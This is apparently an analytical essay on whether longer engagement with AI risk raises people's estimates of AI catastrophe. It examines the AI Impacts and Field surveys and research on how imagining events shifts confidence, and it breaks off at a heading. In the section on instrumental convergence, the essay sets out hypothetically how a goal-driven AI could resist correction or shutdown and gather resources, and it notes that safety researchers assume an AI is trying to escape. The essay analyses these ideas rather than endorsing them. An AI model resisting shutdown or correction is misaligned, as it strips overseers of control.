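# Do people who study AI risk for longer give higher estimates of catastrophe, and why?

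## What the surveys ask, and what counts as time spent on AI risk

A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or another outcome about as bad and permanent. People in the field often call it "p(doom)". Published estimates range from effectively zero to 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun at the low end and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the high end.

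Some of this spread is correlated with how much people have thought about the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. On a question about extinction and similar outcomes, the median answer was 9% among people who had given the matter "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, and 5% among those who had given it little. The gap varies by question, but it is common enough to need explaining.

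There are at least three explanations, and all could be partly true. The learning explanation is that engagement (how much a person has thought, read or worked on AI risk) raises estimates because people meet good arguments and evidence. The selection explanation is that the worry comes first, and people with higher estimates are more likely to take up the subject and stay with it. The socialization explanation is that people who join a community adopt the estimates of those already in it. Grace and colleagues mention the first two, writing that more thought presumably makes for better predictions, but that people may also think a lot about a topic because it concerns them.

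### What people are estimating

Much of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, its lead researcher, Katja Grace, surveyed people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, asking nearly the same questions each time.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), every respondent gets one question about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent gets one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment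 of the human species". AI Impacts lists the answers to all four questions.

| Outcome | Condition or date | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | Assumes HLMI will exist | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
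| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | Within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The 10% is odd because people gave higher answers to the narrower question than to the broader one. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, but random assignment should have made the groups alike, so the wording probably caused the difference, perhaps because a named cause is easier to picture.

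The 9% mean is also odd because it is the lowest in the table, although "extremely bad" sounds like the broadest of the four categories and assuming that HLMI exists should, if anything, push the answer up. Having to share 100 points among five boxes may hold the last box down. A change of wording moved the median from 5% to 10%, about as much as the difference between people who have thought a lot and people who have thought a little. Any comparison of the two groups has to use the same question for both.

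One of the most important features of the wording is whether the outcome is extinction alone. AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it does not know how much of the probability its respondents place on literal extinction, and how much on disempowerment or some other very bad result. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction. This also matters when comparing people by their engagement with AI risk, because someone who has read about permanent loss of human control may count it as "extremely bad", while a newcomer thinks only of everyone dying. The two would then give different estimates even if they agreed about what is likely to happen.

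The questions also differ in whether they set a deadline. A deadline cannot raise a consistent person's estimate, since anything that happens within a century also happens at some time. In the table, the mean is 16.2% without the 100-year limit and 14.4% with it, and the median is the same. Either respondents expect nearly all of the danger to fall within the next 100 years, or they paid little attention to the limit.

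The last is the condition, meaning whether the question assumes that HLMI will exist. Suppose someone thinks that HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, that it would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, and that no lesser AI could cause one. Their estimate would be 10% if the question assumes HLMI and 8% if it doesn't. The difference will be very large for someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive, but small for many AI researchers. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047.

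Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions, partly for this reason. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions left out the mechanism, the AI's capabilities and the timing. These objections apply more to some questions than to others. The three extinction questions do not require respondents to assume HLMI, one of them names a mechanism, and another sets a time limit. But none of them describes what the AI can do, and van Erven is right that respondents must fill that in for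 themselves. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before they answer. AI Impacts does not claim that they do, and it calls the results rough estimates.

The format of the answer can also matter a great deal. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about extinction risk from AI in two ways, and the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. The lower answers came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own medians. It argues that someone who really means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to type 5%. It also argues that if practice with small probabilities lowered estimates that much, people who had thought a lot about AI risk should give lower numbers than everyone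 else, and they don't. This is a fair reply for surveys of AI researchers, who are used to numbers, but it is less reassuring for surveys of the general public.

Studies also ask different groups different questions. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked about extinction by 2100, without mentioning disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and 3% among AI experts. Those two figures can be compared directly, but the 0.38% and the 5% from the AI Impacts survey came from different people answering different questions.

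Public statements are even less precise. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave the estimate in its headline without a time frame. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* went on to specify the next ten years, which makes it a much stronger claim. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That quote gives no number, and it describes a broader outcome than extinction, since humanity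 could lose control for good without dying out.

### Stand-ins for time

Nobody in these surveys kept a log of hours. What the researchers have are stand-ins, and each captures something a little different.

The AI Impacts surveys ask respondents to rate how much thought they have given in the past to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The lowest of the five options is "very little", explained as "I can't remember thinking about this". The middle option, "a moderate amount", is for people who read something about it now and again. "A lot" means having thought enough to have views of one's own, and "a great deal" means that the subject has been a particular interest. In 2023, 10.3% chose "a great deal".

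Anyone can answer the scale quickly, but it doesn't measure hours. Its answer options refer first to memory, then to conversation and reading, and finally to opinions and interest. Someone who formed a firm view in one weekend can honestly tick "a lot", while someone who has read an article every month for ten years may tick "a moderate amount". People also compare themselves with those around them, so a researcher whose colleagues talk about AI risk constantly may rate the same amount of thought lower than one whose colleagues never mention it.

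The phrase "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines" also covers more than risk. It includes cures for diseases, lost jobs and new kinds of government, and a person could spend years on any of these without reading an argument about extinction. But it leaves out work on the failures of present-day systems, which many researchers would count as work on AI risk. We also can't tell from the answers what people read or whether they found it convincing.

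Familiarity with particular ideas is a more concrete measure. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and asked them to rate how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 21% of the experts said they knew this term well or fairly well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. According to the paper's table, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

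Knowing the vocabulary may not reflect understanding. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so many people must have held the idea without knowing its name well. Someone can also know a term thoroughly and think it is nonsense. And because a particular community uses these terms, a high score may come from long study or from having friends who talk that way. That makes it hard to use the scores to separate the learning explanation from the socialization one.

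Another limit of Field's study is that it contains no estimates of the probability of catastrophe, despite the "P(doom)" in its title. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, among them "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", so the results concern attitudes to risk.

A researcher can also set the amount of reading directly. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then asked about the nine statements again. This solves the problem of self-rating, because everyone in a group has read the same thing. But the reading took under five minutes, so the experiment would miss any effect that builds slowly, through months of objections and replies. The participants also didn't choose their text, whereas people who study AI risk outside an experiment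 choose nearly everything they read. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading to the last part of the survey.

### Years in AI are not years on AI risk

The remaining indirect measure is time in a job, which is easy to count but can mislead. Someone can build image classifiers for twenty years and think about extinction less than a first-year student does. Field found signs of this split between technical experience and attention to risk. The safety researchers knew the safety terms much better than the other experts did, and the machine-learning terms slightly less well. They made up about 9% of the sample, or some ten people, so the small difference on machine-learning terms may not mean much.

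In the AI Impacts data, the two kinds of experience even have opposite relationships to estimates of catastrophe. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The share was 54.4% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48.0% among those with twenty or more. These groups overlap, since everyone with twenty years also has ten, so comparing veterans directly with newcomers would show a somewhat wider gap.

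Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority makes little difference, and other measures of seniority support this. Respondents with at least 100 citations were at 62.3%, above the average, and those with at least 10,000 were at 56.3%, just below it. This is weak evidence that long experience of AI reassures people, because the twenty-year group is older, entered the field in a different period and may work on different problems. But the figures do rule out the claim that anyone who spends longer around AI becomes more worried. The higher estimates are associated with thinking about very advanced AI and its effects.

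### Comparing people and following them

A cross-sectional comparison looks at different people at one time, so it cannot show whether any of them changed their mind. For example, suppose people who have lived on a street for twenty years like it more than newcomers do. Living there may have taught them its good points, those who disliked it may have moved away, or neighbours may have praised it so often that everyone came to agree. A questionnaire handed out on one afternoon would give the same result in all three cases.

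To find that out, someone would have to ask each household on the day it moved in and again years later. The difference between a household's two answers is a within-person change. It would show whether opinions rose, but not whether the street or the neighbours caused the rise. The researcher would also have to track down the families who left, because reinterviewing only those who stayed would bring back the selection problem.

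The figures that link more thought to higher catastrophe estimates in the AI Impacts surveys are cross-sectional. Repeating a survey does not change that unless the same people answer and their replies are matched. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts had invited a random half of the authors at two conferences in 2022, and all the authors it could reach at six venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues checked whether the wider sample explained the change, and found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held much the same views as the rest. Opinion among AI researchers may well have shifted, but some individuals could have raised their estimates while the average fell. Field's before-and-after ratings do follow the same people, but only over the few minutes it takes to read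 an excerpt.

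## How strong the link is in surveys

The clearest evidence of a link comes from the 2023 survey's extinction questions, on which Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. The paper's appendix has a much wider gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance. Those percentages conflict with the rest of the paper and are probably wrong. Without them, the survey shows a modest difference on the extinction questions and identical medians on the question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

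### Why 9% against 5% is a modest gap

The gap between 5% and 9% may overstate the link, because a median can exaggerate a small difference when people answer in round numbers, as most people do with probabilities. Few respondents would answer 9%, so a median of 9% probably means that the group split almost evenly between answers of 10% or more and answers of 5% or less, with the midpoint falling among the few answers in between. A few different answers could have moved the median to 10% or to 5%.

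Suppose 50 out of 100 engaged researchers answer 10% or more, and 44 out of 100 other researchers do. The medians could easily be 9% for the engaged researchers and 5% for the others, even though only six more people in a hundred answered 10% or more.

The survey's totals suggest that the true difference isn't much bigger than that. Of the 2,637 people who answered one of the three extinction questions, about 47% gave 10% or more. The engaged researchers' median was 9%, so at most half of them did. If that median pools all three questions, which isn't clear from the paper, the share of engaged researchers who gave 10% or more was at most about three percentage points higher than the share in the whole sample, and at most about six points higher than the share among everyone else. The gap between the engaged researchers and the people who had thought little could be wider, because "everyone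 else" includes a large middle group who had thought "a moderate amount".

Individuals also differ far more than these groups do. In Grace and colleagues' January 2024 preprint, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points on the general question about "future AI advances" and 29 points on the question about losing control of AI. So how much a researcher has thought about the subject is a poor guide to their estimate.

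Median estimates differed at least as much by place of education as by amount of thought. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe. Academics and people in industry both had a median of 5%. The paper compares one characteristic at a time, so some of the difference by amount of thought could be due to region, or the reverse. It also gives no margin of error or group size for the 9% and 5% medians by amount of thought.

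The people who replied may also differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. It took sensible precautions by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress and offering $50 for taking part. It also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common.

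Those checks are reassuring about background, but nobody knows what the non-respondents think about AI risk. Non-response would make the link misleading only if it skewed the sample of engaged people differently from the sample of unengaged people. Researchers who have studied the arguments and found them silly may be especially likely to delete the invitation, which would make engaged people look more worried than they are. Engaged researchers who are worried may be tired of surveys, which would have the opposite effect.

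Grace and colleagues point out that only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", so enthusiasts can't have made up most of the sample. This makes it less likely that they skewed the survey's overall medians. But they could still have skewed the comparison between respondents who had thought more and less about the subject, because this 10.3% makes up a substantial part of the engaged group.

The previous survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), can't settle the matter because it doesn't split the answers by amount of thought. Its overall medians were 5% for extinction from AI advances and 10% for extinction from failure to control AI, the same as in 2023. Only 149 people answered the question about AI advances and 162 the one about control, so a split would have left small groups and unreliable medians.

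### The 71% that does not add up

The 71% and 34% figures come from the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, which every respondent got. An appendix table gives the shares of people who gave more than a 10% chance to the best and the worst of the question's five outcomes. It covers 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" and 621 who had thought "a little" or "very little". For "extremely bad", the shares are 71% of those who had thought more and 34% of those who had thought less, while for "extremely good" they are 41% and 68%. If these numbers were right, engaged AI researchers would be far more pessimistic than their colleagues.

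The next table in the appendix gives the median answers to the same question for people who had thought more and people who had thought less. A group's median restricts what share of the group can have answered more than 10%. If the median is 5%, that share can be at most half, and if the median is 15%, it must be at least half. Most of the reported shares fall outside these limits.

| Outcome and group | Median | Share above 10% that the median allows | Share above 10% in the paper |
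| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad, thought more | 5% | At most half | 71% |
| Extremely bad, thought less | 5% | At most half | 34% |
| Extremely good, thought more | 15% | At least half | 41% |
| Extremely good, thought less | 10% | At most half | 68% |

Only the 34% figure fits. The two tables even conflict on who is more hopeful. People who had thought more gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome, but a much smaller share of them gave it more than 10%.

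Loose wording could explain part of this. Elsewhere the paper has "greater than 10%" for figures that its chart labels "10% or higher". If the table of shares has the same slip, 68% is compatible with a median of exactly 10%, because the 68% would include everyone who answered 10%. But the 71% and the 41% would still conflict with their medians. The two tables may also divide people differently. The table of medians doesn't define its groups, and one of them may include the people who had thought "a moderate amount".

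A head count avoids that problem because it doesn't use the medians by group. In the group of 1,113 people, 71%, or about 790, gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%. In the group of 621, 34%, or about 211, did so, which brings the total for the two groups to about 1,000. Across the whole survey, 2,704 people answered this question, and 38% of them, or about 1,030, gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more. That leaves fewer than 30 such people among the roughly 970 respondents in neither group, most of whom presumably had thought "a moderate amount".

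So under 3% of the people in the middle would have given 10% or more, compared with 34% of those who had thought less and 71% of those who had thought more. This is possible but very hard to believe. The implied share for the middle group is probably even lower, because the figure of 1,030 includes everyone who answered exactly 10%, a popular round number, while the table of shares is supposed to leave those people out.

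The two tables already conflicted in the preprint by Grace and colleagues, which has the same numbers. In December 2024, AI Impacts announced a reanalysis of the survey, with new charts and open-source code, but the journal version published ten months later had the same two tables. It doesn't mention the mismatch, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell how it arose. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone who can use statistical software should be able to recompute the four shares quickly. Someone who hasn't done that should not quote the 71% or the other three shares beside it.

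### What the medians can support

Unlike the shares, the medians are consistent with the survey's overall results. The 5% for both groups on the "extremely bad" outcome matches the median for the whole sample and for each region and type of employer in the same table. The 9% on the extinction questions is compatible with the totals for those questions. This makes the medians more credible, but they could still be wrong, since an appendix with one unexplained error may have others.

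People who had thought more about the subject gave a higher median when the survey asked about extinction or disempowerment, but the same median when it asked about "extremely bad" outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Round numbers may be part of the reason. On the HLMI question, about 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So about one in five gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%, and most of those probably said exactly 5%. If so, a group's median will be 5% unless its views are quite different from the average.

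For example, both medians could still be 5% if 45% of the engaged researchers and 33% of everyone else had answered 10% or more. These figures are invented, but they are consistent with the 38% of all respondents who gave such answers. The equal medians therefore rule out the huge gap in the table of shares, but they don't show that the two groups answered alike.

For the other outcomes in this question, engaged researchers gave higher median probabilities to "extremely good" (15%, against 10% among people who had thought less) and "on balance bad" (15% against 12%), and a lower one to "on balance good" (25% against 30%). These medians don't suggest that engaged researchers are simply more pessimistic. They may expect AI to matter more in both directions, but differences of three to five points between medians of round numbers are weak evidence for any interpretation.

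The preprint by Grace and colleagues cites the faulty table to argue that practice with small probabilities would not have lowered the respondents' estimates much. The medians are enough to support this argument, because it depends only on engaged people not giving lower estimates than others.

### Familiarity with safety ideas

Field's survey of 111 AI experts measures engagement by familiarity with AI safety terms, which is harder to inflate than a self-rating of how much someone has thought about the subject. It finds a weak link in the same direction. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of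 the variation in agreement.

A correlation of −0.23 doesn't quite support Field's conclusion that a lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with lower assessments of the risk. With 111 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.40, or from a negligible link to a moderate one. But a single rating of a single term is a crude measure of what someone knows, and crude measures tend to weaken correlations, so the underlying link could be stronger.

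The percentages in the paper make the link look stronger. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well (it means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. But only 23% of the experts, about 26 people, knew the term that well, so the 15% is about four people. The gap is smaller for instrumental convergence, where 29% of those who knew that term well or fairly well agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

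The sample is a bigger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard back from about 10%. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and around 100 were PhD students. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from another source, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which Field was attending and which funded the survey. They probably share reading lists, colleagues and perhaps opinions, so they aren't a representative sample of safety researchers.

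Field's survey also includes very few safety researchers. All nine of the averages that Field gives for them are multiples of one-seventh, so the ratings probably come from seven people, fewer than the ten or so expected from the group's 9% share of the 111 respondents. Safety researchers disagreed much more than others with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

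A few people like this can produce much of a correlation by themselves. Suppose the safety researchers rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher on the five-point scale than the other experts did. Together with their much lower rating of "overstated", that difference would give a correlation of roughly −0.16 even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred or so experts. This calculation is rough and the two-point difference is an assumption, but it shows why a correlation among academics and engineers alone would be more informative about the field as a whole.

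Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and sceptics less likely. The effect on the correlation depends on which sceptics didn't respond. If they had never heard of the safety terms, including them would have made the link look stronger. If they knew the terms and disliked the ideas, the true link is weaker than −0.23.

Field's correlation shouldn't be converted into a difference in catastrophe estimates, because people can agree that a risk is overstated without thinking it is low. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% might agree with both if the most vocal people they hear put it at 50%.

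### People who work on the subject or seek it out

Even among the engaged researchers in the AI Impacts survey, most do not work on AI risk. People who do give even higher estimates of catastrophe, but the survey questions differ too much to tell how much higher.

In May 2021, an informal survey went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 44 responded. They estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The median estimate was 20% (mean about 30%) for humanity doing too little technical safety research, and 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

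Those medians are two and three times the highest overall median on the AI Impacts extinction questions, which was 10%, but the outcome is much broader than extinction. A future better than the present could count if it still fell far short of the best possible one. One respondent who answered 50% to the question about AI systems thought a narrower reading would lower the answer to about 15%. The organiser was also known to hold a high estimate, which may have affected who replied and what they felt comfortable saying.

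The survey has no comparison group of people who had thought less about the subject, so it can't measure the link. It does show that people who thought about the subject for a living still disagreed widely. Some respondents gave probabilities of about 2%, and one gave 98%. The organiser, an insider, had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability of more than 10% to a claim close to the survey's one about too little research. Of the 19 respondents who could be matched to that prediction, 11 (58%) did.

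Specialists in existential risk gave only somewhat higher estimates than AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 4.75% among the specialists and 3% among the AI experts. There were only 15 specialists, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap a good deal, at 1.9% to 14% for the specialists and about 0.5% to 10% for the AI experts.

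Recent evidence of concern among AI researchers is often about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This result can't be converted into an estimate of catastrophe, because a researcher could support a slowdown because of lost jobs or misinformation and still put the chance of extinction very low.

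The highest estimates come from people attending a public event on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts question about "future AI advances". Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

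The paper lists several reasons for the difference: the audience chose to come, the populations were different, and AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys. The question had also changed, with a parenthesis added that included the word "unimpeded", and people picked from ranges instead of typing a number. There is no way to tell how much of the 45-point gap each of these explains. But it is hard to attribute most of the gap to study. Going to a public event takes only an evening, and the attendees, who had formed their estimates before they arrived, gave a median well above those of the professionals in 2021, even though the professionals were asked about a broader outcome.

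## The case that people learn from the arguments

Even if studying AI risk explains little of the Harvard audience's high estimates, it could explain the smaller gap between engaged AI researchers and their colleagues. According to the learning explanation, newcomers start with estimates that are too low because they know the arguments only from films and headlines, and they raise their estimates once they learn the actual arguments.

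Field comes close to this view, concluding that scepticism among AI experts may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Public discussion often presents what Field calls "cartoonish" versions of the concerns, such as the Terminator films, and even AI experts hear more about these than about the technical work. Skill in building AI may not help much in understanding its risks, and Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity.

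Field also asked the experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Another said that people assume the warnings are only about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Someone who thinks the worry is only about conscious AI or large language models can easily dismiss it without having considered the actual arguments.

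But unfamiliarity can't fully explain why experts disagree. Many experts in Field's survey must have been unfamiliar with instrumental convergence but still thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Others were still sceptical just after reading the text Field gave them. One dismissed it as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another complained that it extrapolated naively from a few data points. These people disagreed with the premises, and more reading of the same kind probably wouldn't have persuaded them.

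The psychologist Geoffrey Miller told the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025 that people who know more about AI generally have a higher p(doom). After Miller posted the talk on an online forum, a commenter asked for evidence and argued that many people at AI companies know a great deal about AI without being so worried. Miller then narrowed the claim to knowledge of AI risk and AI safety. The narrower claim fits the surveys better, in which people with long experience of AI give slightly lower estimates.

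Miller supported the narrower claim by saying that most of the billions of people who know nothing about AI risk estimate it at zero. It would be more accurate to say that they have no estimate, and if they did start at zero, their estimates could only rise. As the commenter pointed out, a rise when people first hear about the subject doesn't show that estimates keep rising as they learn more. The AI Impacts surveys compare AI researchers with each other, and most of those researchers have probably heard of the risk already.

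### How one argument could change an estimate

Instrumental convergence is a good example of an argument that could change a newcomer's mind. Suppose a newcomer thinks that an AI would resist human control only if it hated people, and that nobody would build such a machine. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose an AI system has a goal and can make plans to reach it.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, keeps the same goal and has more money and computing power. An AI that runs a delivery company can't deliver parcels while it is off.
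3. So a capable planner will tend to protect itself and gather resources, whatever its goal, unless something in its goal or training prevents this.
4. If its goal differs from what people want, they will try to correct it or switch it off, and the system will have a reason to stop them.
5. If the system is also much more capable than people, it may succeed.

According to this argument, an AI could cause a catastrophe without hating people. That removes one reason for thinking a catastrophe is very unlikely, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

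To see how much that could matter, suppose the newcomer thinks four things would have to happen, and gives each a probability assuming the ones above it have happened. The numbers are invented.

| What would have to happen | At first | After the argument | After a reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers build advanced AI that pursues goals of its own | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Its goals conflict with what people want | 40% | 40% | 40% |
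| It resists correction | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| It succeeds, with catastrophic results | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All four | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4% |

Only one number changes when the newcomer accepts the argument, but the estimate rises tenfold.

The last column shows the effect of a common reply, that AI will remain a tool without goals of its own. In Field's survey, 37% of the experts agreed with a statement like this, and one wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". A newcomer convinced by this reply would return most of the way to their original estimate, while still accepting that an AI with goals would resist correction. The strength of the reply depends on what people build, since training a system to carry out long tasks without help makes it less like a tool and more like an agent.

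Two other replies affect the third row. An AI that is unsure what people want may have a reason to let them switch it off, because their wanting to suggests that it is doing something wrong. The argument also covers only what would help an AI reach its goal, not how strongly a real system trained on human writing and feedback would act on that.

### Why learning would raise estimates

Since good arguments can move an estimate either way, the learning explanation needs two further assumptions. The first is that newcomers mostly err in the same direction. If some started too high and others too low, study would bring their estimates closer together without raising the average much. Newcomers may start too low if they have heard only caricatures of the arguments, which are easy to dismiss. But someone frightened by films about AI might become less worried after learning how AI systems work.

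The disagreement among people who work on AI risk is also a problem for the learning explanation. If study corrects a common error, their estimates should end up fairly close together, but in the 2021 survey they were far apart. Study may have raised nearly all of those estimates from different starting points, but something other than shared evidence must still explain much of the spread.

The other assumption is that people who study the subject come across the best arguments on both sides. John Stuart Mill thought that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument". In *Can arguments change minds?*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes considers this too optimistic. Before people weigh an argument, she says, it has to reach them, and they have to decide that its source deserves their time and trust more than the others competing for their attention.

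Arguments for worrying about AI may be more likely to reach people than arguments against. Someone who thinks the danger is serious has a strong reason to write about it at length, while someone who thinks the idea is silly may not bother. Suppose there are three good arguments that should each double the odds of catastrophe, and three that should each halve them. A newcomer who starts at 5% should still be at 5% after reading all six. If they read the three worrying arguments and only one reassuring one, they will end at about 17%, even though they reasoned correctly about everything they read. A careful reader would allow for the missing arguments, but it is hard to know how strong an argument is without reading it.

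Dutilh Novaes adds that discussion among peers reliably helps with problems that have a demonstrable answer, as in mathematics, but that there is no conclusive evidence that it helps with matters of judgement. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe is in practice a matter of judgement, because although a real probability exists, nobody can look it up.

### Thinking about an event can make it seem likelier

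A more serious problem for the learning explanation is that people's estimates can rise even when they have learned nothing. Psychologists have repeatedly found that asking people to imagine or explain an event can make them rate it as more likely.

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major bowl game, but not that it would have a better record, so imagining an outcome does not always make it seem more likely.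 In both experiments, explaining the event had no effect beyond that of imagining it. Carroll suggests that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it, and that imagining it once makes it easier to picture.

The same thing happens when people explain an event. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an experiment in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely. In another study, people were still more confident a week later in theories they had explained. Tešić and Hahn describe the effect of explanation on confidence as a consistent finding, and add that people are more likely to believe simple explanations. Instrumental convergence is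 a simple idea, so it may be more persuasive than it should be.

Derek Koehler's review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), suggests a reason for the effect. To explain an event, people temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it fits the evidence, neglecting the alternatives as they do so. Koehler argues that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will make them more confident in it.

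Some AI safety work is this kind of task. To design a defence, a researcher may spend months assuming that an AI system is trying to escape. If Koehler is right, this could raise the researcher's estimate of the danger even if the work produced no evidence that a system would try to escape.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, attribute the direction of the effect to how easy the event is to imagine. People who try to imagine catching a disease and find it hard may conclude that they are unlikely to catch it. Most newcomers probably find it hard to picture how AI could cause human extinction, but people who have read several detailed scenarios can do so easily. Ease of imagination may therefore make newcomers' estimates too low, engaged people's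 too high, or both, and the gap between the two groups doesn't show which.

In the 1970s, the social psychologist Abraham Tesser found that people who spent time thinking about something they already liked or disliked often came to feel more strongly about it, even without a set task or new information. This is less of a problem for the learning explanation, because it would make mildly worried people more worried about AI and mildly dismissive people more dismissive. That might help explain why people who have thought a lot about AI risk disagree so much, but it would raise their average estimate only if most of them started out worried. Tesser was also studying attitudes, which can become stronger without changing a person's estimate of a probability.

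All of this research is about subjects other than AI risk, and many of the experiments gave students a brief task and little reason to look for counterarguments. Years of study could strengthen these effects or make them fade.

### Support theory

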